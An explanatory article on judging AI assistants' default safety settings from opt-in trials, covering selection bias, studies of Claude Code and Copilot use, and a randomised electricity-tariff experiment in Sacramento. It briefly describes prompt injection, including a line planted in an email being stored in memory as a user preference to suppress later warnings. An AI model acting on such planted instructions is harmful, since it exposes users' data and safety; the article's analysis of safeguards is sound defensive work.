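# Judging default safety settings in AI assistants from opt-in trials

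## What an opt-in trial measures and what a default decision needs

A default setting is the configuration that a user has without choosing anything. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have many defaults, and some affect safety: whether the assistant asks before it deletes a file, which content it filters out, what it remembers about the user. Developers often release a new safety setting as an option first, watch how it works for the people who switch it on, and later decide whether to switch it on for everyone. An opt-in trial is a test on users who chose to switch a setting on or to join the test. Whether its results would hold if the setting were the default is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different choice. Economists faced the same problem earlier with pension plans and electricity tariffs.

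Suppose an assistant has an optional setting that checks the web pages and emails it reads for hidden instructions, and blocks actions that seem to follow from them. A fifth of users have switched it on. Harmful incidents, such as a leaked password or a deleted folder, happen in 4 of every 10,000 sessions among these users and 14 of every 10,000 among everyone else. The developer must decide whether to switch the setting on for all users. With the invented but plausible numbers used below, doing so would prevent 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, even though the two groups differ by 10.

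### Which defaults matter for safety

A default is safety-relevant if it changes the likelihood of harm to the user or to anyone the user's actions affect. Permission prompts are the clearest example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the programmer's own machine. Users choose a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, it stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network.

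Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build products on the Gemini models, lists adjustable content filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. For Gemini 2.5 and later, these are off by default because Google relies on the models' own behaviour in most uses. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on and nobody can adjust them. The programmer keeps or changes the filter defaults for everyone who uses the finished product. Age protections apply to users directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in a more protected version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

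*Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives a reason to treat an assistant's memory as a safety setting. A saved preference, such as a request for short answers, can lead the assistant to drop a warning from a later answer about health or money. *What should AI forget?* (2026) focuses instead on the sensitive facts that memory retains, and recommends protecting them by default because users cannot be relied on to make the right privacy choice at the right moment.

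Data sharing also belongs on the list. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Sources can disagree about whether a setting has a default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes Anthropic's change of August 2025 as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the same change as a choice that each user must make, at sign-up or in a pop-up window, to keep using Claude. A required choice is not quite a default, although a preselected answer would act like one.

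A change of default can add a protection or replace one. Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is an added protection. It limits or turns off features such as live web access and file downloads to make it harder for prompt injection (an attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that the assistant reads) to extract private data. It remains optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as unnecessary for most users. Auto mode in Claude Code, which became a default in August 2026, replaces the user's approval of the agent's actions with review by a second AI model. An added protection usually makes the assistant somewhat less convenient and leaves safety no worse, but a replacement can leave people less safe if the old protection worked well for them.

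### Three groups of users

Choosing a default requires knowing how each user would act when the setting is optional and when it is already on. Active joiners switch it on when it is optional and keep it when it is the default. Passive users keep whatever they are given. Active leavers switch it off when it is the default and leave it off when it is optional. This division comes from *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* by Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), who applied it to an electricity company's customers. A fourth type would switch the setting on when it is optional and off when it is the default, but they assume that nobody does this, and the arithmetic below relies on the same assumption.

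Users who keep a default setting do not necessarily approve of it. In interviews for *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the activity records that services such as Google keep on their users, most participants had left the defaults alone. One looked at account settings only when a problem came up, another thought a change would make no difference, and a third was afraid of breaking a working email account. People with these reasons would probably have kept the opposite setting just as readily.

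Which group a person falls into depends on the setting and on how the developer offers it. The same person may be an active joiner for a content filter and passive about memory. Some users who would stay passive if the setting were a switch three menus deep will join if a pop-up window offers it.

### The effect of a default

Let p_J, p_P and p_L be the shares of active joiners, passive users and active leavers, which add up to 1. Let t_J and t_P be the average effect of the setting on joiners and on passive users, counted here as incidents prevented per 10,000 sessions: the rate without the setting minus the rate with it. (Strictly these should be shares of sessions. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, they are shares of users as well.)

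When the setting is on by default, joiners and passive users have it and leavers do not. Compared with a world in which nobody has the setting, the population average therefore changes by

p_J × t_J + p_P × t_P

The leavers add nothing to the sum because they go back to what they had before. If the developer made the setting compulsory, the sum would gain a third term, p_L × t_L.

An opt-in trial contains only joiners. Its comparison group is sound if the developer gives the setting to a random half of the people who ask for it, so that the two halves are alike on average. The difference between the halves is t_J, the setting's effect on joiners. The trial does not measure t_P, the effect on passive users, however large or carefully run it is. Uptake also reveals p_J, the share of users who are joiners, but the people who did not opt in are a mixture of passive users and leavers, and nobody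 can tell these apart until some of them receive the setting by default.

Two standard quantities can be written with the same symbols. The offer effect, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone offered or assigned a setting, whether or not they use it. It is p_J × t_J for an optional setting and the full sum above for a default. The effect among the enrolled is the average effect on those who have the setting on because of the offer or the default. It is t_J for an optional setting. For a default, it is the full sum divided by p_J + p_P, which is the average of t_J and t_P weighted by the sizes of the two groups.

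In the example, joiners are 20% of users, passive users 75% and leavers 5%. Joiners would have 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions without the setting and have 4 with it, so t_J is 6. The table shows the effect of switching the default on at four possible values of t_P, all in incidents prevented per 10,000 sessions.

| Effect on passive users (t_P) | Result of a randomised trial among volunteers | Offer effect of the default | Effect among the enrolled under the default | Gain over leaving the setting optional |
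|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| −2 | 6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The trial result is the same in every row. The last column matters for the developer's decision, because the joiners already have the setting and will keep it either way. The new default adds p_P × t_P, so the safety case for the change depends entirely on the one effect that the opt-in trial did not measure. The offer effect of the default would be the right figure only if the alternative were to withdraw the setting altogether.

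The same calculation is needed for a safeguard's drawbacks. A safeguard has a catch rate, the share of dangerous actions or harmful content that it stops, and a false block rate, the share of harmless actions or content that it stops. People who asked for a strict setting may put up with false blocks that would drive a passive user to a product with weaker safeguards. For example, OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, so even excellent results among them would be weak evidence for taking live web access away from everyone else.

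### Why trial and default results can differ

The gap between t_J and t_P comes from differences between joiners and passive users. Four other factors can make a default's result differ from a trial's, some of them even if the two groups were exactly alike.

The people who join an opt-in trial can differ from those a default would affect. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on a five-month deployment of an AI assistant for policy and development research, and warns that voluntary participation may have favoured more engaged users. In the example of the hidden-instruction check, someone who opts in may well have connected the assistant to a work inbox, where the check has something to protect, while a passive user who only asks for recipes gains almost nothing from it.

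**The same people may behave differently.** Someone who went looking for a setting knows that it is on and roughly what it does. For example, a person who chose to have the assistant add a caution to answers about medication reads the caution, but might scroll past it as boilerplate if it were on by default. The formula above uses the same t_J for both situations. Fowlie and colleagues also make this assumption and say they cannot verify it directly.

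A setting's effect is the difference it makes compared with what the person would otherwise have done, which varies from user to user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, while other users approved actions by hand. Automatic review adds a check for users who bypassed the prompts, but for a programmer who reads every command, it replaces a check that may have been better. If volunteers come mostly from one of these groups and users who simply keep the default come mostly from the other, the same software will affect them differently.

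*Remembered as Brief* points out that assistants write memory from what they read. A line planted in an email can therefore be stored as the user's own preference and suppress a later warning. Attackers gain little from planting such lines while few people use memory, but once it is the default, nearly every recipient is a target. A trial on a small share of users cannot reproduce this change in the environment, and the formula leaves it out because it treats each person's result as independent of how many others have the setting. After release, developers can keep a random holdback group on the old default for comparison, but its members are also exposed to the changed environment.

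Measured incident rates could differ between an opt-in trial and a default even if the true rates were equal, because developers can't detect incidents equally well in all accounts. Developers find many incidents by reviewing sessions that an automatic filter has flagged. In its analysis of real Claude Code use, Anthropic drew flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to data use. Anthropic also keeps consumers' chats for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. If a user reports in March a leak that began in January, the developer may be able to trace it only if that user allowed training.

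### Why switchers and non-switchers make a poor comparison

The figures at the start of the example, 4 incidents against 14, did not come from a randomised trial. They compare people who switched the setting on with people who did not, and this comparison fails to recover even t_J. Non-joiners have 14 incidents per 10,000 sessions without the setting, whereas joiners would have had 10. The gap of 10 is therefore made up of two parts:

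14 − 4 = (10 − 4) + (14 − 10) = 6 + 4

Of the difference, six is the setting's effect on joiners. The other four are selection bias, the error caused when the people or sessions observed differ from those the conclusion is about. Joiners were already more careful, so the comparison mistakes the effect of their care for an effect of the setting. A randomised trial among volunteers removes this bias because both halves consist of joiners and have the same baseline of 10.

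A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, shows how large the error can get by simulating 50,000 users of a software product with an optional agent mode that raises the task completion rate by 8 percentage points. In the simulation, 65% of heavy users and 12% of light users opt in, and heavy users complete more tasks even without the mode. Comparing users who opted in with those who didn't gives an apparent gain of 21 points. The data are synthetic and concern productivity, so they show only that ordinary-looking differences in uptake can more than double an apparent effect. The size of the error for a given safety setting would have to be measured.

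The error can also make the setting look worse than it is. Suppose the people who switched on the hidden-instruction check were mostly executives whom attackers single out, and that they would have 25 incidents per 10,000 sessions without the check and 19 with it. Comparing their 19 with the 14 among everyone else would make the check seem to cause five extra incidents per 10,000 sessions, when it prevents six.

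## How people who opt in differ from everyone else

The size of this error depends on how much volunteers differ from other users in ways that affect harm. Most trials of AI tools can't measure that difference because they include only volunteers. A British government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, came closer to measuring it because some users had asked for the product and others had not. However, the trial tested a whole product rather than a safety setting.

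### Volunteers and randomly chosen staff in a government trial

The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of M365 Copilot from October to December 2024 with 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that about 70% went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, spread across the department's directorates and grades. Since the volunteers already had licences, this sample was probably mostly people who had not volunteered. Someone who receives a tool without asking for it is in much the same position as a user under a new default.

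Most of the figures come from a diary. For one week in November, the department asked licence holders to note each task they used Copilot for, how satisfied they were and whether they checked the output. It received 312 diaries and had permission to analyse 300. Volunteers wrote about 246 of those (82%) and randomly chosen staff about 54 (18%). If exactly 700 licences went to volunteers and 300 to randomly chosen staff, then 35% of volunteers and 18% of the others supplied a usable diary. Volunteers had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence, which may explain some of the gap.

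Of the 300 respondents, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. The department found no statistically significant difference between volunteers and randomly chosen staff, either in satisfaction or in willingness to recommend the tool. It therefore left the diaries unweighted, although its own test showed that volunteers were over-represented. This is weak evidence that the groups were alike, because with 246 volunteers and 54 randomly chosen staff, the margin of error on the difference in the share satisfied is about 13 percentage points either way. The 54 had also agreed to keep a diary, and they may have liked Copilot better than the randomly chosen staff who ignored the request. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), a summary on a government blog, reports the 72% but not how many respondents were volunteers.

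Use and error-checking matter more than satisfaction for a safety default, but the department does not report either separately for the two groups. Microsoft's dashboard showed that 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week, but it had no data on individuals, so nobody could split the figure by group. The department could have split the diary data, which recorded whether people checked each output and whether they had come across false information presented as fact (22% had, 43% had not, and most of the rest were unsure or gave no answer). The department also lists tests of whether the two groups differed in hours of training and number of tasks recorded, but does not give the results.

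The trial therefore could no longer show whether people who are given an AI tool check its work as carefully as people who asked for it. In interviews, some users admitted that they did not check every output, especially if nobody else would see it. If this habit is more common among people who did not ask for the tool, a trial on volunteers understates how many errors end up in finished work. But careful volunteers may also notice and report more false statements than careless users, which would make the same tool look less accurate.

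### Refusals in a randomised experiment

A trial can assign a tool at random and still recruit an unrepresentative sample. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in its work on programmers. Its first study, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. In August 2025 it began a second study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks. Negative figures in the table mean developers finished faster when they could use AI.

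| Study and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the figures from the second study unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR thinks its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed, though less than developers' rising expectations of AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting the kind of task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

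Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would shorten five of them by 10% and the other five by 50%. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, although the average across all ten is 30%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it only balances the submitted tasks.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Unlike withholding tasks, this distorts the comparison even for work that entered the experiment. If the developers abandoned the long tasks, the average time without AI is too low. METR considers this problem less severe than the refusals.

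METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. It believes AI helped them more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It also says selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to estimate roughly how much selection could have lowered the measured speedup. That speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains, which gave a speedup of about 20%. This figure illustrates the possible effect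 of selection and is not a corrected result, because nobody has data on the missing tasks and TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards a high speedup.

METR measured speed, so its conclusion about the direction of the bias does not apply to harm. A developer might randomly assign volunteers either to approve each of a coding agent's actions or to let it run unsupervised. People who leave the agent working overnight would not volunteer, because they might be assigned to approve every action. Without them, the trial would understate how inconvenient manual approval is. It would probably also understate the harm from unsupervised runs, because the longest and least closely watched ones would be missing.

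### Experience, or who keeps using the tool

Some of the keenest users of AI did not take part in METR's experiment. Logs of ordinary use have the opposite problem, because they reflect only active and frequent users (*Attention to Non-Adopters*, 2025).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such logs from Claude Code. Anthropic grouped interactive sessions by how many sessions the user had already had, including only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when the user sends a message until the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

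Anthropic's explanation is that as people come to trust the agent, they stop approving every action and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also says that part of the rise may come from users gradually changing the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

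The same pattern would appear if users who auto-approve were more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that of 1,000 new users, 200 always auto-approve, 800 always approve by hand, and nobody's behavior changes. At the start, 20% of sessions run on auto-approval. If 90 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 reach session 750, the share at that point is 90 out of 210, or 43%. Interruptions can rise in the same way. If the auto-approvers interrupt in 19% of turns and the others in 1.5%, and everyone has the same number of turns per session, the average rises from 5% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but both of Anthropic's curves could arise this way without anyone learning anything.

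The users with the most sessions are unusual. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone in it who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day since signing up. Users probably auto-approve more as they gain experience, and those who keep using the assistant were probably also more inclined to auto-approve from the start. To separate these effects, an analyst could look at the first 50 sessions of the people who reached 750. If they already auto-approved 40% of those sessions, they were different from the start, whereas a rate of 20% would mean that they had changed.

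A trial of fewer approval prompts among experienced volunteers would make the setting look safer as a default than it is, whether those volunteers learned to supervise the agent through practice or were careful from the start. If supervision improves with practice, new users will be at greater risk until they catch up. If the careful supervisors are simply the ones who stay, many people who receive the setting by default may never watch the agent closely, and the harm would last longer.

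Differences in task difficulty can push the bias the other way. On its public API (which other companies use to build on its models), Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it offers is that experienced users may submit a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Volunteers for a permissive setting might thus supervise agents better and also give them more dangerous tasks. Their incident rate could then be higher than that of passive users, who mostly ask for small edits.

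Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures a related difference across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, with Claude rating each user's expertise at the task. A prompt typically set off about 5 actions in sessions rated novice and 12 in sessions rated expert. If every action carried the same risk, an expert's prompt would be 2.4 times as risky as a novice's, and a trial full of experts would find more incidents per prompt even if the agent were equally safe. Novices also gave up more easily. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novice sessions ended as failures without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. People who often fail also seem likely to stop using the product, though these figures only cover abandoned sessions.

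Such differences also make productivity comparisons harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That figure may partly reflect who chose to adopt the mode.

New users can also change an average even if no individual behaves differently. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They then became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the users were more varied and partly because people had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. A developer who changed a default at such a time and compared harm before and after could mistake the effect of new users for an effect of the setting.

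Researchers who took measurements at the start of a study can check whether the people who stayed differ from those who dropped out. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up 149 people a year after a five-week study and heard back from 114. The 114 had used AI less at the start than the 35 who dropped out, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The two groups had similar levels of dependence on AI. The study could not compare them on problematic use, its main outcome, because it measured this only at the follow-up. With 35 dropouts, the check could have missed a sizeable difference. If heavy users were more likely to leave, the follow-up would tend to understate problematic use.

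### Evidence from medical research and workplace health

*Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment* reports on GAMEPAD, a trial that tried to get patients to walk more. The researchers randomised how they recruited patients, asking some to opt in and telephoning others unless they had opted out. Enrolment was more than three times as high in the opt-out group, with the largest gains among Black patients. The opt-out group also included more women and more people with signs of low socioeconomic status, but the trial was small and the differences in patients' characteristics were not statistically significant. Once enrolled, both groups followed the programme and increased their step counts at similar rates.

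This is some evidence against assuming that people who need prompting will be less engaged. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the opt-out framing from that of the telephone calls. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, a review of such experiments, reports a smaller effect from a single Australian study of 152 people, most of them older and better off. Recruitment was 19 percentage points higher with opt-out consent (95% confidence interval 3 to 35), and the review rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

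Opt-out recruitment is also much weaker than a default, because it usually means that researchers may contact anyone who has not declined, and each person must still agree to join. *Practical application of opt-out recruitment methods in two health services research studies* describes two studies of American veterans that recruited this way and still enrolled only 12% and 21%. They sent between 4.3 and 9.2 information packets per participant. The researchers warn that people who use health services least may also be the hardest to reach. Similarly, an AI developer that invites users to a trial with a pop-up will attract more people than it would with a switch hidden in a menu, but users who close every pop-up will keep the default they are given and never appear in the trial.

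Even after a study is over, some people are missing from the data because they refuse to let anyone use their records. The resulting error, called consent bias, occurs because those who agree differ from the population under study. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of the reuse of health records, examines the consent rate separately from the representativeness of those who consent. This separation is needed because a higher consent rate helps only if the additional people make the sample more like the population. If 90% of users share their data but the remaining 10% handle the most confidential material, the developer will still underestimate leaks.

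Workplace wellness programmes, which pay or encourage employees to look after their health, show the limits of comparing participants with non-participants. According to Payne, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*, most of the evidence for these programmes comes from such comparisons, so good health that members already had can be mistaken for an effect of the programme. The economists Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif avoided this problem at the University of Illinois by choosing at random who was eligible for a programme. *Distributional Treatment Effect with Latent Rank Invariance* (2024), which revisits their experiment, gives their estimate that eligibility raised medical spending by $10.80 a month, with a p-value of 0.937. If the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least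 this large about 94% of the time.

The experiment also has a selection problem. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation under Noncompliance in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (2024) reports that the university invited 12,459 employees and 4,834 of them, or 39%, joined the study. Random assignment covered only those who joined, so the result provides little evidence about the other 61%. The same paper examines whether the lack of an average effect hides benefits for some employees and harm to others. The average effect of a safety default could likewise hide benefits and harms among people who opt in and passive users.

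### Traits to record before a trial

A developer can find out how joiners differ from others only if it records the relevant traits for everyone who could have joined. It needs to do so before the trial, because a setting can change how people work. The Department for Business and Trade collected nothing from its participants before they had Copilot, so it could not compare them before and after. Good records also make statistical correction possible later, to the extent that these traits account for the difference. Seven are worth having for most safety settings:

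- Experience with the assistant, counted in earlier sessions and in months since sign-up. Someone with 200 sessions in a month is a different kind of user from someone with 200 in a year. Experienced joiners will usually make a permissive setting look safer than it would be for beginners.
- Task risk, including whether the assistant can reach private data, send messages or delete things. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of actions on the public API appeared to be irreversible, so a sample can look typical on average and still lack the few users who matter most. Joiners with riskier work make any setting's incident rate look worse, but they also give a protection more harm to prevent.
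- Technical skill at the task itself. Anthropic's expertise ratings treat a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language as a beginner, and a job title would miss this. Skilled joiners recover from mistakes that would defeat a passive user, so a trial among them understates lasting damage.
- Care in reviewing, for example how often people reject a proposed action and how long they take to decide. Careful joiners have fewer incidents with or without a safeguard. The safeguard may then appear to prevent little, when it would prevent more among people who approve everything.
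- Age, or at least whether the user is a minor. Adults who opt in to a content filter reveal little about teenagers who receive it automatically, and teenagers may try harder to get around it.
- Plan type. On a company plan, an administrator may have chosen the setting, in which case having it switched on reveals nothing about the individual user. Paying customers also tend to use an assistant more, and so have more chances to run into harm.
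- Consent to data use. A group in which fewer people consent can look safer than it is, so developers should at least count the accounts that withhold consent, even if they cannot read the sessions.

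## An experiment that randomised the default: electricity pricing in Sacramento

The way to find out how passive users will respond to a setting they have never had is to give it to them and measure what happens, because records of users' traits can't show this. Fowlie and colleagues analysed an experiment that did this with electricity prices in Sacramento, California, in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021), published in the Review of Economic Studies. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it matters here because some households were offered a new tariff as an option and others received the same tariff as the default, so it directly measured the gap between joiners and passive households.

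### Design and take-up

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company, ran the experiment in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Electricity costs much more to supply on hot afternoons, when demand peaks, but most American households pay the same price at every hour. SMUD tested two tariffs that charged more at peak times. Under critical-peak pricing, a kilowatt-hour (kWh) cost 75 cents from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, which SMUD announced at least a day ahead. Under time-of-use pricing, it cost 27 cents during the same hours every working day. Both tariffs were slightly cheaper than the standard one at all other times.

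SMUD randomly assigned about 174,000 eligible households to ten groups, and Fowlie and colleagues use five of them. SMUD offered critical-peak pricing as an option to 9,190 households and made it the default for 846. It offered time-of-use pricing as an option to 12,735 and made it the default for 2,407. A control group of 45,839 stayed on the standard tariff and heard nothing about the programme.

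Households in the option groups received two packets by post and a notice on the front door, and SMUD ran a telephone campaign for two months. Those in the default groups received one packet and a reminder postcard. The packet told them they would move to the new tariff unless they opted out. After 1 June 2012 nobody could join, but anyone on a new tariff could leave at any time.

SMUD left out households with solar panels and those in its medical assistance programmes, among others, so the results don't cover people who need electricity for their health. These people may have been the least able to cut back on a hot afternoon.

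When critical-peak pricing began, 20.1% of households in the option group had joined and 96.0% of those in the default group had stayed. By the end of the second summer, the shares were 18.9% and 89.4%, excluding households that had moved. Take-up of time-of-use pricing was similar. SMUD had expected 10% to 15% to opt in and only about half to stay under the default, so even the share of passive households was hard to predict.

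### How much each group cut its use

The table shows how much electricity use fell between 4 and 7 p.m., in kWh per household per hour. "Hot days" are the twelve days each summer with critical-peak prices.

| Tariff and days | Joiners | All enrolled under the default | Passive households | Offer effect as an option | Offer effect as the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-peak, hot days | 0.658 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.129 | 0.305 |
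| Critical-peak, other working days | 0.146 | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Time-of-use, hot days | 0.480 | 0.136 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| Time-of-use, other working days | 0.287 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.100 |

Households normally used about 2.5 kWh an hour on hot afternoons. On critical-peak pricing, joiners cut this by about 26% and passive households by about 10%.

The figure for passive households comes from comparing the two offer effects. Joiners have the tariff in both groups and leavers have it in neither, so the difference between the groups must come from passive households. Averaged over everyone, that difference is 0.305 − 0.129 = 0.176 kWh. Passive households made up 76% of the population at the start and about 70% at the end, so dividing by their average share of roughly 73% gives about 0.24 kWh per passive household. The estimate is fairly imprecise because the default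 group had only 846 households, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.35.

The effect among the enrolled, 0.330, is then a weighted average. At the start, joiners were 20.1 of every 96.0 households on the default tariff, which gives them a weight of about 0.21:

0.21 × 0.658 + 0.79 × 0.242 ≈ 0.33

### Two wrong forecasts

Suppose SMUD had run only the opt-in trial, correctly guessed that about 92% of households would stay under the default on average over the two summers, and assumed that they would all respond as the volunteers did. It would have predicted a reduction of 0.92 × 0.658, or about 0.61 kWh per household. The actual reduction was 0.305 kWh, about half the prediction.

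If we assume that only people who asked for the tariff would cut their use, the prediction is 0.129, less than half of the true figure.

Both errors are larger when measured against the decision SMUD faced. Offering the tariff as an option already saved 0.129, so making it the default added 0.176. The first forecast of this addition is 0.48, nearly three times the actual figure, and the second is zero. The sceptic's mistake would have been expensive. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that over ten years, across all of SMUD's residential customers, time-of-use pricing would lose the utility $0.5 million as an option and gain it $23 million as the default.

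In the table, the response of passive households ranges from 11% of the joiners' response (time-of-use pricing on hot days) to 61% (critical-peak pricing on other working days), within one city and one experiment. These results therefore don't support a rule that a developer could use to predict passive users' response by discounting its volunteers' results by a fixed fraction. Part of the variation may come from recruitment. SMUD told households in the time-of-use option group that their start might be delayed until 2014, which may have attracted a different sort of joiner.

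The traits that SMUD recorded did not explain the gap either. Joiners and passive households on critical-peak pricing had used almost the same amount of electricity before the experiment, 26.8 and 27.0 kWh a day. Joiners were more likely to be on SMUD's low-income rate (29%, compared with 19% of passive households), but low-income joiners cut their use by only 0.27 on hot afternoons, while other joiners cut theirs by 0.82. Reweighting the joiners to match the incomes of passive households would therefore raise the forecast from 0.66 to 0.71, further from the true figure of 0.24.

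### The second summer

On critical-peak pricing, the joiners' reduction on hot afternoons fell from 0.714 in the first summer to 0.588 in the second, while the passive households' reduction grew from 0.186 to 0.310. Joiners responded nearly four times as strongly as passive households in the first summer and about twice as strongly in the second. The pattern was much the same among households that stayed on one tariff throughout, so the departure of unresponsive households does not fully explain it. SMUD would have underestimated the default's potential effect if it had stopped after one summer.

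Some passive households may have needed a reminder that prices had changed. On critical-peak pricing, households whose bills rose by more than 20% in the first summer cut their use less than others that year, but partly caught up in the next. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the high bills caught their attention. On time-of-use pricing, which had a much lower peak price, the passive households' response stayed close to its small starting value and the joiners' response faded.

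### Why so many households kept what they were given

Fowlie and colleagues used 2011 electricity records to calculate how much each household would gain or lose on the new tariff if it didn't change its usage. The expected gain barely predicted who joined. Among households offered time-of-use pricing as an option, each extra dollar of expected gain raised the chance of joining by 0.03 percentage points. For critical-peak pricing, it had no detectable positive effect. Of the households that opted out of critical-peak pricing, 48% gave up a tariff that would have saved them money.

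The effort of switching does not easily explain this. If effort were the obstacle, the households with the most to gain should still have switched. Switching took a phone call, a text or an email, but when the researchers fitted a model based on switching effort to the data, it implied that joining critical-peak pricing cost the average household $1,303 in effort. The model also implied that leaving cost minus $1,003, which would mean people were willing to pay to opt out.

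Procrastination is only a slightly better explanation. It should matter less when there is a deadline. The option groups had one, so households with larger expected gains should have been more likely to join. This relationship was weak for time-of-use pricing and absent for critical-peak pricing.

Fowlie and colleagues favour inattention as the explanation for why households stayed on the default tariff. They think most households never worked out whether the tariff would suit them, which was reasonable because knowing would have been worth only about $3 to $31 over two years. They can't rule out that people took the default as a recommendation from a company they trusted. SMUD's customers were unusually satisfied with it, and more of them might have opted out if they had trusted the company less.

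Both default tariffs cost some households more than the standard tariff would have for the same electricity use. In the critical-peak default group, 29% of households paid more, by an average of $17 over the experiment. In the time-of-use default group, 55% paid more, by an average of $26.

### What the estimate for passive households assumes

Estimating the two offer effects requires few assumptions beyond random assignment, and the groups used similar amounts of electricity before the experiment. The estimate of 0.242 for passive households requires further assumptions.

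This comparison assumes that the offer changes electricity use only by changing who is on the tariff. That assumption would fail if letters and phone calls reminded people to save energy even when they declined. The option groups received far more of these messages, so such an effect would inflate the option group's 0.129 more than the default group's 0.305 and make passive households look less responsive than they were. Households that turned down the critical-peak option used 0.012 kWh less than the control group on hot afternoons, a difference that could easily be chance. For the time-of-use option, the difference was 0.025 kWh and statistically significant, although people who decline an offer may also differ from the control group in other ways.

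The estimate also assumes that joiners respond equally strongly whether they signed up or received the tariff by default. Another SMUD group, which had signed up for time-of-use pricing but had to wait until 2014 to start, provides a test of this. These households cut their use on hot afternoons by 0.098 while still paying the standard price. If signing up caused the cut, the passive response to time-of-use pricing could be up to 0.023 higher than the estimate of 0.051. The researchers think this overstates the problem, because survey answers suggest that some of these households believed they were already on the new tariff.

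The estimate for passive households assumes that nobody would join an optional tariff but leave a default one. Some people might do so if they resent a change they did not request. If they would have cut their use as much as other joiners, the estimate is again too low. No household received both offers, so we can't identify these people from the data, but only 4% of households had left the critical-peak default by the time it began, which limits how many there could have been.

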